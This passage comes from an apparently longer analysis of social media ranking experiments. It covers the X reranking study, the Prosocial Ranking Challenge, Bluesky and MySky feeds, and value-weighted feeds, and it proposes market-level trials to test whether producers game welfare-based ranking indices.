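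In their audit, Milli and colleagues also considered ranking by users' stated preferences instead. They found that such a feed would contain less anger, partisanship and hostility, but might reinforce echo chambers. Stated preferences are a small example of a subset proxy here, because they measure satisfaction with each tweet but not exposure to other people's views. Nobody in the audit used the alternative feed over time, so the audit can't show whether people would have become more or less content with it.

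### Ten days on X

Researchers outside the platforms can change what volunteers see by having them install a browser extension that reorders a platform's posts before they appear. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this on X with 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. *Science* published the study in 2025.

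A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. Two treatment groups used the normal feed for three days. For the next week, one group had hostile posts moved far down its feed, while the other had extra hostile posts placed near the top. Each treatment group had its own control group.

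| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment, with controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger reported while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Share of posts reposted: treated, control | 0.46%, 0.74% | 1.07%, 0.52% |
| Share of posts liked: treated, control | 4.15%, 4.96% | 5.46%, 4.48% |

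The effects on warmth are statistically significant but imprecise. The first could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Most participants noticed no change in their feed, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The difference in anger did not show up in the survey after the experiment.

None of the differences in engagement is statistically significant. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any effect is likely to be small, but the figures don't quite support that. Compared with their controls, people shown fewer hostile posts reposted 38% less, and people shown more hostile posts reposted about twice as much. Both differences could be chance in a trial of this size, but they are in the direction one would expect if hostility increases engagement, and losing a third of its reposts would matter to a company.

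The trial still shows that one additional signal can change how people feel about each other within a week. The signal worked more like a limit than a term in a weighted sum, because a post with four of the attitudes moved down the feed however engaging it was.

### Six months on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the largest trial of this kind so far. Its organisers invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms, had judges choose three, and added two of their own. Between September 2024 and February 2025, 9,386 people used either one of the five rankers or the normal feed on Facebook, Reddit and X (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*). "Bridging" posts in the table are ones that help people relate to each other across a political divide.

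| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered posts with insults or moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of the two parties | Not significant |
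| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones both parties' supporters would value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it has widened in America every two and a half years. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and 0.32 minutes a day more on X. The increase on X is better evidence than the ten-day trial that a platform can make its feed less hostile without losing its audience.

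Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other side may be depressing, or that the rankers needed more testing with users. Either way, the trial produced a trade-off between lower polarisation and better user experience, both of which a welfare index would probably include. An index that weighted the two equally, in standard deviations, would show a small net loss from the five rankers, while one that gave polarisation twice the weight would show a small net gain.

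The news result is the most instructive for a capability index. Add News was designed to increase what people knew, and it filled up to 15% of their feeds with reporting matched to their interests. After months, their scores on a test of news knowledge had not changed significantly. In Sen's terms, the ranker supplied a resource, but the functioning did not improve. An index that measured "following public events" by the amount of good journalism in the feed would have recorded a large gain.

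The trial also found no effect on wellbeing, but it could easily have missed one. For an effect of 0.027 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level, the standard error must be below about 0.014. If the standard error for wellbeing was about that size, an effect had to be at least roughly 0.04 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is 0.08 points on a life satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2, four times the effect in the earlier example of a life satisfaction trial.

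The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance, and three changed significantly. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, three or more significant results would occur about 1% of the time, so the rankers probably had some effect. It is less clear whether adding signals helped. The ranker that also lowered toxic posts had a significant effect on polarisation and the simpler version did not, but the difference between the two was too small to distinguish from chance.

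The extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people use social media on their phones, so changing someone's whole feed could have a larger effect.

A smaller trial ran on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build feeds, so it didn't need an extension. Researchers at Northwestern University gave people one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election: one ranked by engagement, one with the newest posts first, and one that combined three adjustments (Northwestern University, 2026). The combined feed lowered people who post constantly and posts likely to be toxic, and raised posts likely to start a constructive discussion. The Northwestern Institute for Policy Research puts the number of participants at 2,000. People given the combined feed were exposed to less toxic content and enjoyed the platform no less. Reduced exposure is close to what the feed was built to produce, so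 the finding about enjoyment is more informative.

### Feeds with adjustable values

These trials gave everyone in a group the same weights. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) let people set their own weights for 19 basic values, about as many dimensions as a capability theorist might want. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified these values across cultures. They include caring, achievement, tradition and independent thought, and Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with values that tend to conflict on opposite sides.

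A language model rates from 0 to 6 how strongly a post expresses each value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the software ranks posts by the weighted sum. The model's ratings were slightly closer to the average human rating than a typical individual rater's were.

In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed side by side and had to say which contained more of a value they held strongly. They chose correctly 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Success ranged from 100% for the preservation of nature to 47% for avoiding upsetting others. In a second experiment, 250 people used sliders for all 19 values. The more values they adjusted at once, the harder they found it to recognise the result, though this effect levelled off. The resulting rankings had almost no relation to X's, with an average correlation of 0.06 (1 means the same order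 and 0 means no relation).

These experiments show that a language model can apply a long list of values to a real feed, and that people can see the difference. Nobody used the feeds for longer than the experiment, so the results don't show that anyone is better off. A post that expresses caring also might not make its reader feel cared for or behave more kindly. The difficulty with several sliders also matters for participatory weighting, because people who can't tell what their weights have done can't easily correct them.

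MySky, a feed on Bluesky that grew out of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, offers a much simpler choice. It scores each post on predicted engagement and on how constructive it is. Reasoning, curiosity and personal experience raise the constructiveness score, while scapegoating and moral outrage lower it. Users decide how much each score counts and which sources the posts come from. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 people were using MySky by the end of August 2026.

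No results on how those users are doing seem to be public yet. The number of users is a measure of engagement, and people who seek out a constructive feed may differ from those who don't in ways that would bias a simple comparison. The developers could learn a good deal by giving new users a random starting position for the slider and surveying them a few months later.

### Producers who never noticed

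The trials show that adding signals to a ranker can change what users feel and report over weeks or months. They could not test whether the gains would last if a platform adopted the new ranking.

| Feed | Users' outcomes compared with a control group | Producers had a reason to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2018 score | Only in the company's own tests | Yes, for years |
| Reranking on X | For one week | No |
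| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | For up to six months | No |
| Bluesky trial | For eight weeks | No |
| Feeds ranked by Schwartz's values | No | No |
| MySky | No published results | Very little so far |

No row in the table has both. In the Challenge, a few thousand people, divided between five rankers, saw altered feeds on platforms with hundreds of millions of users, so a politician who wrote angrier posts lost nothing by it. The software faced little pressure either, because each ranker applied its classifiers to a few dozen posts at a time and did not learn over the months which posts they would misclassify.

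Stray and colleagues say that their design can't measure how producers would respond. They think the Challenge probably captured the lasting effect on users, who tend to adjust to a new ranking within about three months. They expect producers to make the effect larger, because journalists and politicians have a reason to write constructive posts if those posts spread further.

That may be right, but Facebook's managers also expected a score with a benign purpose to bring out better posts. The hopeful case depends on whether writing something constructive is the easiest way to get a high constructiveness rating. It may have been in 2024, when nobody was trying to get a high rating. A producer today could ask a language model to rewrite an attack on immigrants as a thoughtful personal story full of curiosity and compassion, and test versions until the classifier rated one highly. Sustained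 use also changes users. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models how a ranking affects what people do and how their behaviour then affects the ranking. A trial on a small share of users leaves this loop almost unchanged.

### An experiment on whole markets

To find out whether the gains last, a platform would have to change the ranking for most of a producer's audience. It could do this by randomising places instead of people. Local newspapers, councils and campaigners in one city mostly write for readers in that city, so a city or region can serve as a small market with its own producers. Facebook has already varied its formula by country, giving 11 countries a different balance between MSI and video in 2018.

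In half of the markets, 90% of users would get the index ranking and 10% would stay on engagement ranking. In the other half, the shares would be reversed. The platform would tell producers roughly what the index measures, as it would have to after a launch, and would spend two years retraining the ranker to raise the index. A shorter trial might end just as producers were learning what the new ranking rewards, since Peretti's email to Facebook came within a year of the 2018 change and the parties' complaints came soon after. As in the smaller trial of a capability forecast, an outside body would collect the results, using surveys and practical tests that are not part of the index.

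This gives four groups of users. The figures are invented, and show wellbeing in standard deviations relative to the first group.

| | Most of the market on engagement ranking | Most of the market on the index |
|---|---|---|
| User's own feed ranked by engagement | 0 | −0.03 |
| User's own feed ranked by the index | +0.04 | −0.01 |

The left-hand column shows the kind of comparison made in the Challenge, and the index succeeds by that test. The right-hand column shows the market after producers have learned to write for the index, when everyone is worse off than under the old system. But a company that had launched the index everywhere and kept a control group on engagement ranking would see only the right-hand column, where the index still wins by 0.02, and would conclude that the launch was working. It could detect the proxy failure only by comparing markets.

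The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 0.2% of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between markets, after adjusting for each market's starting point, and the outside body surveys 1,000 people in each market. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations between two sets of markets would then require about 53 markets in each set. Even surveying an unlimited number of people in each market would only reduce that to about 35. A third set of 53 markets could use a single well-tested score, to test directly whether several dimensions hold up better than one. The United States has about 210 television markets, enough for all three sets.

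If wellbeing fell in the index markets, the cause could be the producers or the platform's own software. To find out which, the platform could keep a small random sample of users in those markets on the original index ranker. Those users would see the same producers' posts, but without two years of retraining in the ranker. If they did better than other users in those markets, the retraining would be at fault. Outside readers who don't know which market a post came from could also rate samples from before and after, to see whether the posts themselves had changed.

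Few companies will agree to this without some sign that it is worth the trouble, and a prize contest could provide one within three months. Researchers would recruit a few hundred experienced producers and pay each according to the scores of their posts. A third would be paid by engagement, a third by a single satisfaction score and a third by the index. Readers who knew nothing of the payments would see the posts in a feed like MySky and later take tests of what they had learned and how they had fared. If the producers found a way to raise the index without benefiting readers, the platform could drop or repair the index before using it in any city. A good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one, because a few hundred people working for three months will find fewer tricks than an industry with years to look for them.
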